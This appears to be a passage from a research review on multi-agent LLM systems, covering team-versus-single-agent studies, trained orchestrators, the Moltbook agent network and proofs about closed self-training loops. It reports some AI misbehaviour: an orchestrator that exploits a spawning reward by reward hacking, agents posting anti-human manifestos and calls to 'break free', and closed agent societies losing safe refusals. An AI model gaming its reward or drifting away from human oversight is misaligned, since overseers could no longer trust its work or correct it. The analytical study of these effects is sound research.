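Another set of theorems seems to show that a group of agents can't outperform a single agent that has the same information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from the fact that a summary can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it summarises. An agent that has all the material can therefore do at least as well as one that sees only another agent's summary, because it could write any helpful summary itself. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result for hierarchies of agents, and concludes that they are useful only when some constraint, such as the limited amount of text a model can read at once, prevents one agent from seeing everything.

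*PACE* (2026) points out that Tran and Kiela's result requires the single agent and the group of agents to use the same number of reasoning tokens, and the single agent to reason as well over a long text as over a short one. Real models often get worse as the text grows. Anchan and Sen illustrate this with an agent that checks a list of transactions, using made-up but plausible numbers. A fresh agent gets about 1% of transactions wrong, but an agent that has kept all its earlier work in view has an error rate of 19% by the hundredth transaction. Handing over to a fresh agent has about a 2% chance of failure in their example, because the summary it receives leaves something out.

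With these numbers, one agent would complete 100 transactions without a mistake about once in 50,000 attempts. Twenty agents that each took five transactions would succeed about 16% of the time. So a group can do something that one member working alone practically cannot, even if all the members are identical. In an experiment with a similar task, splitting the work did better than using one agent at every length where Anchan and Sen's model predicted it would.

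This supports the patchwork hypothesis better than the financial report does, but the benefit comes from starting with a fresh context, and a single agent can get much of it by summarising its work and discarding the details. The benefit may also fade as models get stronger. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) finds that when messages lose information, splitting work helps stronger models less or even makes their results worse, because they can already pick out what matters from a long text.

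Anchan and Sen also cite a proof by Ao and colleagues that is more relevant to closed loops. It shows that a network of agents can't outperform an ideal central decision-maker with the same information unless new external signals come in. Agents could gain a lot by searching different archives or running different experiments. If they only exchange opinions, they can at best make fuller use of the information they already have.

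### Collective stupidity

Petter Holme, a network scientist, doubts that combining agents will make them smarter overall. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a friendly reply to Evans and colleagues, he argues that groups have mechanisms of collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence. He suggests that the two might now be in balance. If so, collective intelligence would have brought humanity to its present knowledge, which AI has absorbed, but neither people nor agents would get much further. He cites the diminishing returns of academic science as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't simply grow with group size.

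Holme offers this as a possibility and says nobody knows whether it is true. He also distrusts analogies between agents and human society, including his own, and warns about promises from people with vested interests. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas are all affiliated with a Google research team.

Research on agents gives some support to the worry. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites one study in which populations of agents developed collective biases, and another that linked dense communication to settling on scientific ideas too early. Agents built on the same model may be especially prone to these problems, because they are likely to share blind spots and so mistake agreement for confirmation.

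Proponents answer that the outcome depends on how people organise the group. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, regardless of who fills them. They want designers to give agents similar institutions, with hierarchy, specialisation and deliberate disagreement. They also note that AI researchers have used almost none of what social scientists know about teams. Tomašev and colleagues propose markets with rules on reputation and auditing, though mainly to keep agent groups safe. Liao and colleagues blame the failures of current multi-agent systems on poor design.

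This is a reasonable answer, because the same people can form a good committee or a terrible one. But it can also excuse any failure, since supporters can always say that a team that did badly had the wrong structure. To make the claim testable, they would have to name the right structure for a task before the agents attempt it. Someone also has to notice when an institution is failing and change it, and Evans and colleagues don't leave that to agents alone. They want people and agents to hold different roles in the same institutions and to check each other's power.

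## A controlled comparison of single agents and teams

Supporters of agent teams are accused of blaming every failure on bad organisation. They could answer this charge by predicting which structure suits which task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), from Google and MIT, looked for rules for making such predictions. (Yubin Kim, the first author, is not the Kim of the society-of-thought study.) They tested nine models in five designs on six benchmarks. One model was unavailable for two benchmarks, so the 2026 version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now more than a year old.

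The five designs were:

- **Single agent:** one agent does the whole task.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator hands out work to three agents and checks what they return, for up to five rounds.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and agree on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, who can also message each other.

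All five used the same tools and task instructions. The group also reports equal budgets, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but its other figures don't fit this. Single agents and centralised teams succeeded about equally often overall (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agents had three times as many successes per thousand tokens. The teams therefore seem to have used more tokens, which may explain some of their wins and makes their losses stronger evidence against them.

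### Where teams won and lost

The table gives the single agent's success rate and how much higher or lower two of the team designs scored, relative to that rate.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
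| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Centralised teams succeeded on 63.1% of the financial tasks, a relative gain of 80.8% over single agents. Decentralised teams did somewhat better than single agents on web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all the benchmarks and team designs, using a team lowered performance by 0.3%.

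Financial analysis suits a team because its parts are separate. One agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can look at the effect on operations. A single agent went through these parts one after another and covered too little.

Crafting is different, because each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe research to one agent, the inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The third agent could have looked up the recipe instantly and could already see the inventory, so the other two only added messages.

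Larger teams also take more turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. If the budget really stayed at 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have about 30 tokens per turn, compared with about 670 for a single agent.

The group also tested mixed teams of strong and weak models on web research, which bears on the patchwork hypothesis. Centralised mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while decentralised ones scored 2 points higher. But none of the weaker models specialised in anything the stronger ones couldn't do.

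### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A simple model shows how such a ceiling can arise. Suppose a team rescues a share *r* of the tasks that a single agent would fail, and spoils a share *s* of those it would have solved. The team breaks even when the single agent's success rate is

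*r* / (*r* + *s*)

*PACE* derives the same formula for a round of debate. If *r* is 18% and *s* is 22%, the team does as well as the single agent when that agent succeeds 45% of the time. When the single agent succeeds 30% of the time, the team gains 6 percentage points. At 70%, the team loses 10 points because there are few failures to rescue and many successes to spoil.

The evidence for the exact 45% figure is weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest when they call the ceiling their most robust finding. Results from the same benchmark tend to resemble each other, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the statistical term that produces the ceiling was no longer significant (p = 0.105). The direct link between the single agent's success rate and the success rates of all systems remained significant, but it mostly means that easy tasks are easy for teams too. The office tasks are also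 an exception, since single agents succeeded on 62.9% of them and decentralised teams still did better. But the 45% rule held for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks.

Even if the ceiling is real, whether a model is above it depends on both the model and the task. A better model exceeds it on today's tasks but can still fall below it on harder ones, so the finding doesn't imply that teams will stop being useful as models improve.

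### How errors spread

In a long task, small errors add up. If an agent has to complete ten steps, gets each one right 95% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes correctly about 60% of the time. Adding a checker that catches 80% of the mistakes and always gets them fixed cuts the chance of a mistake surviving from 5% to 1% per step and raises the success rate to about 90%.

A checker can also reject correct work. If it spoils 2% of the correct steps, the success rate is 75%. If it spoils 5%, the rate is 55%, which is worse than having no checker.

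Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. In an independent team, no agent checks the others' work, so mistakes go straight into the combined answer. In a centralised team, the orchestrator can detect that two results conflict or that an agent has lost an earlier fact.

These numbers are estimates, based on the agents' records, of how much extra work coordination failures cause, not of how many more tasks fail. Single agents failed 53.4% of the time, centralised teams 53.7%, and independent teams 63.0%, or about 1.2 times as often as single agents. The amplification factor also had no significant effect of its own on success once the analysis included other measures, such as efficiency. So the study supports checking, but the benefit in finished tasks is much smaller than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

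### What the 87% means

The group combined its findings into an equation that predicts how well a given model and design will do on a task. The equation explains about 37% of the variation in results left out when fitting it (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler equation, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so adding the detailed measurements of coordination improves the predictions very little.

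The equation does better at ranking designs. It correctly predicted the best of the five for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, whereas a random choice would be right 20% of the time. But those configurations came from the same benchmarks used to fit the equation. The 87% is not a success rate on tasks, and it doesn't show that the equation can predict the best design for a new kind of work.

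The equation also failed a small test on newer models, in which Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on web research. It predicted that the hybrid design would do best for all three, with 56% success. Hybrid teams reached only 39% to 44%, and another team design beat them each time. The best teams still beat the single agents, with 48% against 45% for GPT-5.2, 50% against 36% for Gemini 3 Pro and 48% against 34% for Gemini 3 Flash, though picking the best of four designs after seeing the results favors the teams.

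Most of the teams had three or four agents, and a side experiment used up to nine, so the study can't show what happens with thousands of agents, as were used in the work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The software and command-line benchmarks used only 20 tasks each, so each score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

### Teams against repeated attempts

A team should also beat the cheaper alternative of running one model several times and taking the most common answer. The independent teams in Kim and colleagues' study didn't vote, so they don't provide this comparison. *PACE* collects such comparisons from nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt by one agent, but 53 of those wins disappeared when the single agent could take the most common answer from several attempts. Across 474 comparisons with voting or some limit on resources, teams scored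 an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents.

One of the nine studies, by Choi and colleagues, compared debate with voting alone. Averaged over 14 pairs of model and benchmark, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote over the debaters' first answers, before they had read each other's, 74.7%. The debate used more computation than the vote and was less accurate. This can happen when agents give up correct answers to agree with the others. In an experiment with a small Llama model from 2024, *PACE* found that debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate attempts.

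Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so the average may understate how well teams perform in general. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, as in a multiple-choice question. If agents write five different reports, something has to read them all and choose one.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela gave one agent and five team designs the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best team design 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. In a separate test, where 70% of the text the agents had to read was replaced with random tokens, a team that worked step by step clearly beat the single agent. This fits the idea that teams help when one agent can't make good use of everything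 it is given.

Teams look better when a reliable check exists and agents can build on partial results. *WybeCoder* (2026) used agents to write code and prove it correct, dividing each proof into smaller goals. Giving more computation to one such team worked better than starting a second, separate team until the budget reached about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked in sequence, starting again became better after about 22 calls. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), a physics study, agents that shared their findings beat isolated agents with the same instructions, quota and tools. The benefit of adding agents varied by problem. On one problem, the best score rose from 7.06 with 5 agents to 10.56 with 18, but only to 10.76 with 48. On another, 5 agents did as well as 48.

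### Agents trained to work together

Kim and colleagues' agents cooperated only because their prompts told them to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this need for prompting is temporary. People once improved a model's answers by adding "let's think step by step" to the prompt, and training later made this unnecessary. Epoch AI expects training to do the same for teamwork, teaching models when to start other agents, how to divide the work and how to resolve conflicts. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's prompted research team, which beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal test, used 3.75 times as many tokens.

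The best-documented trained orchestrator in a commercial model is the one in Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The developers trained it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. They kept the agents it directed unchanged, so they could attribute any improvement to better orchestration. They mainly rewarded the orchestrator for getting the task right. Early in training, they also rewarded it for starting agents, because otherwise it tended to work alone. To keep it from starting useless agents just to collect that reward, a form of reward hacking, they added another reward for subtasks that the agents finished. They gradually reduced both extra rewards to zero by the end of training.

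The trained system did better than a single Kimi K2.5 on all three benchmarks that the developers chose:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Trained orchestrator with agents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard-to-find facts on the web | 60.6% | 78.4% |
| WideSearch, collecting many facts | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own benchmark | 41.6% | 58.3% |

It was also 3 to 4.5 times faster on WideSearch. But the comparison doesn't hold total compute equal. Kimi Team limited "critical steps", which count the orchestrator's steps plus those of the longest-running agent in each parallel group. If an orchestrator takes one step to start three agents that need 5, 8 and 20 steps, they take 34 steps in total, but only 21 are critical. Adding a fourth agent that takes 15 steps wouldn't change the critical count. This is a sensible way to measure waiting time, but it lets a team do far more work than a single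 agent under the same limit.

Part of the gain also comes from managing context. When the single agent could clear old text from its context during BrowseComp, it scored 74.9%, which cut the team's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The table compares a trained team with one agent, so it doesn't show how much a team that was prompted but not trained would have gained.

There is little independent evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey from May, found no other industrial system whose developer openly described training the orchestrator this way. In *SwarmBench* (2026), Kimi K2.5 ran the most agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved more time by running agents in parallel. According to KDnuggets' *I Tried Kimi Agent and Here’s What I Found*, Moonshot has since raised the limit from 100 agents to 300, which increases capacity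 but does not necessarily improve teamwork.

A much newer Kimi model still makes basic mistakes as a team member. In one exercise from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a team has to choose where a jet should land, and each member knows different facts. Kimi K3.1 Pro used its own weather report to rule out one site, then agreed to a teammate's suggestion of another, where the runway was flooded, without asking what the crew there had reported. The model failed all six runs, although it chose the right site when it had all the facts itself.

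Training can help with this kind of problem, at least in simple cases. In *s^3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small model, with no leader and the same reward for every member. In one task, each agent held a number and the team had to list all the numbers in order. This gets harder as teams grow. If each number reaches a given agent 90% of the time, that agent gets all the others' numbers 73% of the time in a team of four, but only 21% in a team of 16. With eight agents, the trained teams solved more than 25 times as many of these problems as the strongest alternative.

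The other task was to find the exit from a maze, which one agent can do alone. The trained teams cut repeated exploration by nearly half and beat the same number of separate agents by up to 9.4 percentage points, with equal budgets for training and testing. This is the clearest evidence that learned cooperation adds something beyond extra attempts. A single agent with the whole team's token budget might do better than the team because it would remember where it had been, but it would take longer.

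In both cases training changed the weights, but the reward came from outside the team of agents. Jha and colleagues built tasks with known answers, and Moonshot's developers wrote tasks that favoured parallel work and chose how to score them.

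## Moltbook, a social network of agents with no common task

Unlike the trained teams, the agents on Moltbook have no set task and no reward for performance. Moltbook is a discussion site, modelled on Reddit, where AI agents post, reply to one another and vote on posts. It opened on 28 January 2026. People can read it but aren't supposed to write on it.

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, the software Steinberger created. An owner gives an agent a file describing its personality and connects it to the site. The agent then runs every few hours, reading recent posts and deciding whether to write anything. Much of the text that prompts each agent therefore comes from other agents.

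The site grew quickly. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from its first 12 days. In February the homepage listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), but most were silent. Brach and colleagues counted about 35,000 accounts that had posted and 16,000 that had commented. Agents appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

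### How much of it came from people

The security company Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone. Its report, *Hacking Moltbook*, states that 1.5 million registered agents belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. The site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI, and a person could post as one with a simple web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". But an owner could set up 88 agents and leave them alone, so we can't tell from these numbers who prompted the posts.

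In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) used the timing of posts to try to tell which accounts were autonomous and which were influenced by people. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one prompted by a person should post irregularly. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li classed the 15.3% of accounts with a ratio below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% with a ratio above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

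This method probably misses many autonomous agents. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours without human intervention and posts half the time, at random. If *p* is the chance of posting each time it wakes, the ratio is √(1 − *p*), or about 0.71, so the method would class the agent as unclear. It would have to post more than three-quarters of the time to count as autonomous. Over a long record, random skipping can't push the ratio above 1, so it probably explains little of the 54.8%, though an agent that sometimes writes several posts at once could also look irregular. The method can also count human-directed posts as autonomous, since a person can schedule advertisements at perfectly regular times.

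After a 44-hour shutdown, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people were paying attention to the irregular accounts, though it is only a partial check.

Li also traced six of the site's most famous themes to their first appearance. Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion and talk of consciousness all started with irregular accounts, and none of the six themes started with a clearly regular one. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's suggestions for posts. Four accounts that seemed to be working together wrote 32% of all the comments, nearly all of them on one day.

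The religion and the manifestos are therefore poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Human involvement also makes the unfavorable findings harder to interpret, because spam and scripts can hide real exchanges between agents.

### Interaction without influence

If the agents formed a society, taking part should have changed them. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) looked for such changes in 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. The study represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists.

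The average meaning of each day's posts barely changed after the first few days, while individual posts remained very different from one another. A steady average isn't much evidence of a society, since thousands of agents that ignored each other could also produce a steady average.

The tests on individual agents are more informative. One measured whether agents learned from votes. It compared an agent's next ten posts with the top and bottom 30% by score of its previous ten, to see whether the agent moved towards its popular posts and away from its unpopular ones. On average, agents did neither, and the results looked the same when the scores were shuffled at random. Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The agent's writing moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the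 same day.

Li and colleagues call this interaction without influence. However, Brach and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that agents do shift towards the kinds of posts that attract votes. Li and colleagues' finding also rests on the assumption that no people were involved. Two of the four suspicious accounts, EnronEnjoyer and WinWard, wrote about 18% of the comments in this dataset. A script that comments on everything is unlikely to change its behaviour afterwards, so such accounts could make influence look weaker than it was.

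No agents became lasting leaders either. Li and colleagues ranked the agents each day by the attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. Only a handful stood out on any day, and the group kept changing.

The group looked for a shared memory by publishing 45 posts that asked agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Fifteen received comments, five of those drew replies that named a user or post, and only one drew valid recommendations, which disagreed with each other. This suggests that the agents had no shared view of their community. But 81% of all posts on the site received comments, compared with a third of these, so these posts seem to have been unusually easy to ignore. The conclusion therefore depends on the 15 that received comments.

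Conversations were also shallow. Ning Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post, not to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented in return about 1% of the time, compared with 20 to 30% in human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the site may be a thin imitation of human behaviour online, but also that any social behaviour agents have may look very different from ours.

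All these studies measured what agents wrote about and whom they answered, not what they could do. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* points out that the agents have other jobs, such as coding, and compares their visits to programmers' visits to the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. An agent could learn a useful technique on Moltbook and apply it at work without any change in its posts. To detect that, researchers would have to test agents on their jobs before and after they joined.

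### Training a model on the posts

Talking on Moltbook doesn't change a model's weights, but the posts could affect later models if developers train on them. Brach and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small open model, on the Moltbook posts at three levels of intensity. They then did the same with an equal number of Reddit posts. The table shows how often each version picked the true answer on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The original model scored 36.6%.

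| Training data | Light training | Medium training | Heavy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | 23.1% | 21.2% | 18.7% |
| Reddit | 20.9% | 21.3% | 21.4% |

Training on people's writing from Reddit did nearly as much damage as training on the agents' writing, so the result doesn't prove that agents' writing is unusually harmful to train on. The model also gave less acceptable answers to questions about its values after medium training on either dataset, though those scores varied widely.

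The experiment used one model and one test of truthfulness, and nobody selected the posts for quality. It shows that agents won't necessarily improve just by training on whatever other agents say. A loop that keeps only work that passed a test would train agents on very different material.

### The trilemma

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more general argument against leaving agents to themselves. They argue that no society of agents can keep improving itself, remain completely isolated and stay as safe as it was at the start, all at the same time. They define safety broadly, as agreement with human standards of ethics and factual accuracy.

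In their mathematical model, the agents produce *N* pieces of text in each round and then train on that text alone. Isolation means that the next round depends only on the agents' current state. Whatever they know about human standards was therefore there at the beginning, and later rounds can lose some of it but can't add any. (This is one case of a wider limit on what closed training loops can learn.)

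The loss happens because a limited sample leaves things out. If a certain kind of safe behaviour makes up a share *p* of what the agents write, the chance that it is completely missing from a round is

(1 − *p*)^*N*

Suppose the agents refuse a rare type of dangerous request in one text out of 10,000, and each round has 10,000 texts. The refusal will be missing from 37% of rounds. When it is missing, nothing in the training data reinforces the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues assume that it becomes rarer. If its share falls to one in 20,000, it will be missing from 61% of rounds, so each decline makes another more likely. The agents then produce either more unsafe text or a narrower range of safe text, and both take them further from human standards.

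Safety could plausibly erode this way, but "impossible" is too strong, and Wang and colleagues' own formal conclusion is that isolated systems "typically" degrade. Their argument about isolation shows only that the agents' information about human standards can't increase. To show that it falls, they must also assume that behaviour fades without practice and that some safe behaviour is already rare.

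One of their remedies also undermines the impossibility claim. They suggest regularly comparing the agents with the original model and undoing changes that have gone too far. A society could do this without new information from outside by keeping a copy of that model, though it might lose some of its improvements. Their other suggestions include human reviewers and fresh data from the real world, which would end the isolation.

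Wang and colleagues also tested two small closed systems built on the Qwen3-8B model for 20 rounds. In one, an agent wrote questions and another trained by answering them. In the other, agents talked and saved summaries to memory. Both systems became less truthful and easier to trick into giving harmful answers. In the first, the average harmfulness score rose from an already high 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. The experiment had no comparison system that received outside data, which is a serious gap given what Brach and colleagues found with Reddit.

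Their examples from Moltbook are weaker evidence, because the site was not isolated and did not retrain its agents. They present Crustafarianism as a delusion that spread without human correction, but Ning Li traced its founding post to an irregular account. Another example, in which agents cheer on a call for machines to break free, begins with a post by WinWard, one of the four accounts that flooded the site with comments.

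Even if the trilemma holds, it doesn't imply that agents would fail to become more capable. Wang and colleagues say they are not calling self-evolving communities ineffective. A closed society could in principle become very good at some tasks while becoming more dangerous, although a growing disregard for facts would presumably hurt its abilities too.

### Two copies of one model

A much simpler experiment avoids the problem of hidden human authors. In its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended instruction, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or their own existence, then moved on to lavish gratitude and spiritual themes. By the thirtieth turn, many were exchanging Sanskrit words, emojis or blank space. Across 200 conversations, the word "consciousness"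 appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not trained the model to behave this way.

A likely explanation, from Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, is that Claude has a slight bias towards such topics. The bias accumulates when copies respond to each other, whereas a human partner would usually change the subject.

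Later Claude models behave differently, but they still get stuck. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, compares how 30-turn conversations ended for several models. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and disappeared from version 4.5 onwards. 57% of Claude Opus 4.6's conversations and 66% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's dwindled to single emojis. Claude Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the two copies repeatedly discussing their inability to stop talking.

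So the spiritual content depended on how Anthropic had trained a particular model, and better models had not solved the underlying problem as of April 2026. Some of it may have occurred because the copies were forced to continue. When Anthropic let the Claude Opus 4 copies end the conversation, they stopped after about seven turns, before the bliss began.

### The case for a goal

Supporters of agent loops can answer that none of this tests their proposal. Moltbook shows what happens when agents chat without the goal, score and lasting memory that Osmani's coding loop has.

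The reply is mostly right, although Moltbook did have a kind of score in its votes, which measured a post's popularity rather than whether it was true or useful. The point about memory needs more qualification, because an individual agent could remember if its owner allowed it. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes some agents set up for Moltbook with their memory files switched on and others with them switched off. The community lacked a shared record that agents would consult and build on, like the findings that helped the agents in the physics study on Chern insulators.

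Moltbook is therefore evidence against the more ambitious idea that agents will become collectively smarter if enough of them talk to each other. Evans and colleagues could still say that the site lacked the institutions they recommend, but that would mean they were wrong to take its size and liveliness as an early sign of a leap in intelligence.

Incentives may affect how much agents coordinate. Li and colleagues found thousands of posts that helped create cryptocurrency tokens once agents could do so by posting, far more coordination than they found anywhere else on the site. The agents' owners stood to gain from the tokens, so the coordination may reflect the owners' goals more than the agents'.

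Anthropic's report also hints that having a task makes this drift less common. When Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role in automated safety tests, it drifted into the blissful state within 50 turns in about 13% of interactions, whereas most of the free conversations had reached similar themes by turn 30. But the tests paired the model with an auditor instead of a second copy of itself, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

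## Proofs that a closed training loop cannot learn about the world

Agents that have a goal still need a way to tell whether they have reached it. If they judge their own work and then train on whatever they approve, nothing outside the group can correct them. Several papers from 2026 argue that such a system can't learn anything new about the world, however long it runs.

Supporters expect loops to overcome the limits of human knowledge. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model matches its human supervisors in some field, their feedback may no longer be informative enough to improve it. The paper proposes automating the supervision, and it allows outside verifiers, tools and other models as long as people don't have to keep stepping in. The proofs apply only to closed loops, which run without any external signal.

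### The data-processing inequality

The proofs rest on a standard theorem of information theory. It concerns mutual information, written I(*X*;*Y*), which measures how much knowing *Y* reduces uncertainty about *X*. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Suppose *X* affects *Y*, and only *Y* affects *Z*. Then

I(*X*;*Z*) ≤ I(*X*;*Y*)

In words, nobody can learn more about *X* from *Z* than from *Y*. Suppose someone tosses a coin in another room and a witness reports the result correctly 90% of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. A messenger then passes the report on, also with 90% accuracy, so the message is right 82% of the time and carries about 0.32 bits. A perfect messenger would preserve all 0.53 bits, but no messenger could add to them without seeing the coin.

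The proof is short. We can add up what *Y* and *Z* jointly reveal about *X* in either order:

I(*X*;*Y*) + I(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = I(*X*;*Z*) + I(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The bar means "given", so I(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. That is zero, because *X* affects *Z* only through *Y*. The other conditional term, I(*X*;*Y*|*Z*), can't be negative, so I(*X*;*Z*) can't exceed I(*X*;*Y*).

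*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* applied this inequality to messages between agents. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training. (Hanyu Li, the first author, is neither of the Lis who led the Moltbook studies.) Let *X* be the part of the world that a model should learn about, such as which treatments work for a disease. Let *W* be the model's current weights and *W′* its weights after it trains on its own output. If nothing else enters the loop, the world can affect *W′* only through *W*, so

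I(*X*;*W′*) ≤ I(*X*;*W*)

This holds for any method of writing the data and any method of training on it, including methods that use randomness. A model that samples at random will sometimes write a true statement that its training data didn't support, but a closed loop provides no way to distinguish that statement from the false ones.

### Imitation and model collapse

The inequality sets a ceiling without describing what happens below it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work out the case in which each new model simply learns to imitate the last one. (Solomonoff induction is an idealised way of predicting data by weighing up every program that could have produced it.)

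Language models usually train by minimising log-loss, a penalty that is large when the model gave a low probability to the text that actually came next. Let *Q* be the current model's distribution over texts and *R* its successor's. The successor's average penalty is

H(*Q*) + D(*Q*‖*R*)

H(*Q*), the entropy of *Q*, measures how unpredictable the current model's text is, and it doesn't depend on the successor. D(*Q*‖*R*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much *R* differs from *Q*, and is zero only when they are identical. Perfect training would therefore produce an exact copy of the current model.

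Real training uses a finite sample, which can miss rare items, as in the Moltbook trilemma. Suppose 1% of a model's answers mention a certain rare disease, and its successor learns from 100 answers. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If that happens and the successor copies the sample's frequencies exactly, the disease never reappears, because later rounds draw only on what earlier rounds produced. The chance that it has disappeared is 53% after two rounds and more than 80% after ten. The sampling is unbiased, so in some runs the disease becomes more common, and in 1% of runs every answer eventually mentions it.

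Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. Zenil and colleagues measure diversity as the chance that two random answers fall into different categories. They show that resampling with *N* draws removes an average of 1/*N* of this diversity per round, so with 100 draws it halves in about 69 rounds. Diversity falls much more slowly with larger samples, though very rare facts can still disappear.

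A neural network doesn't copy frequencies this literally, and can sometimes generalise to cases missing from its sample. The outcome also depends on what happens to the older data. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites work by Dohmatob and co-workers in which even a tiny share of synthetic data stopped larger training sets from helping. But Li and colleagues cite Gerstgrasser and co-workers, who found that mixing in real data at each round can limit the collapse.

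Zenil and colleagues show that a model can still approach the true distribution as the share of outside data shrinks towards zero, provided the share shrinks slowly enough. In their calculation, each new model's distribution is a blend of the true distribution and the previous model's. If outside data makes up a half of the first blend, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The calculation ignores sampling noise, but it shows why a training set can consist mostly of AI-written text without making the loop closed.

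### The judge whose standards drifted

Li and colleagues also calculate what changes when an external signal *S* enters the loop:

I(*X*;*W′*) ≤ I(*X*;*W*) + I(*X*;*S*|*W*)

The last term is what the signal adds to the information the model already has. For example, once the model can predict all the results of a set of tests, those tests add nothing and the loop needs harder ones.

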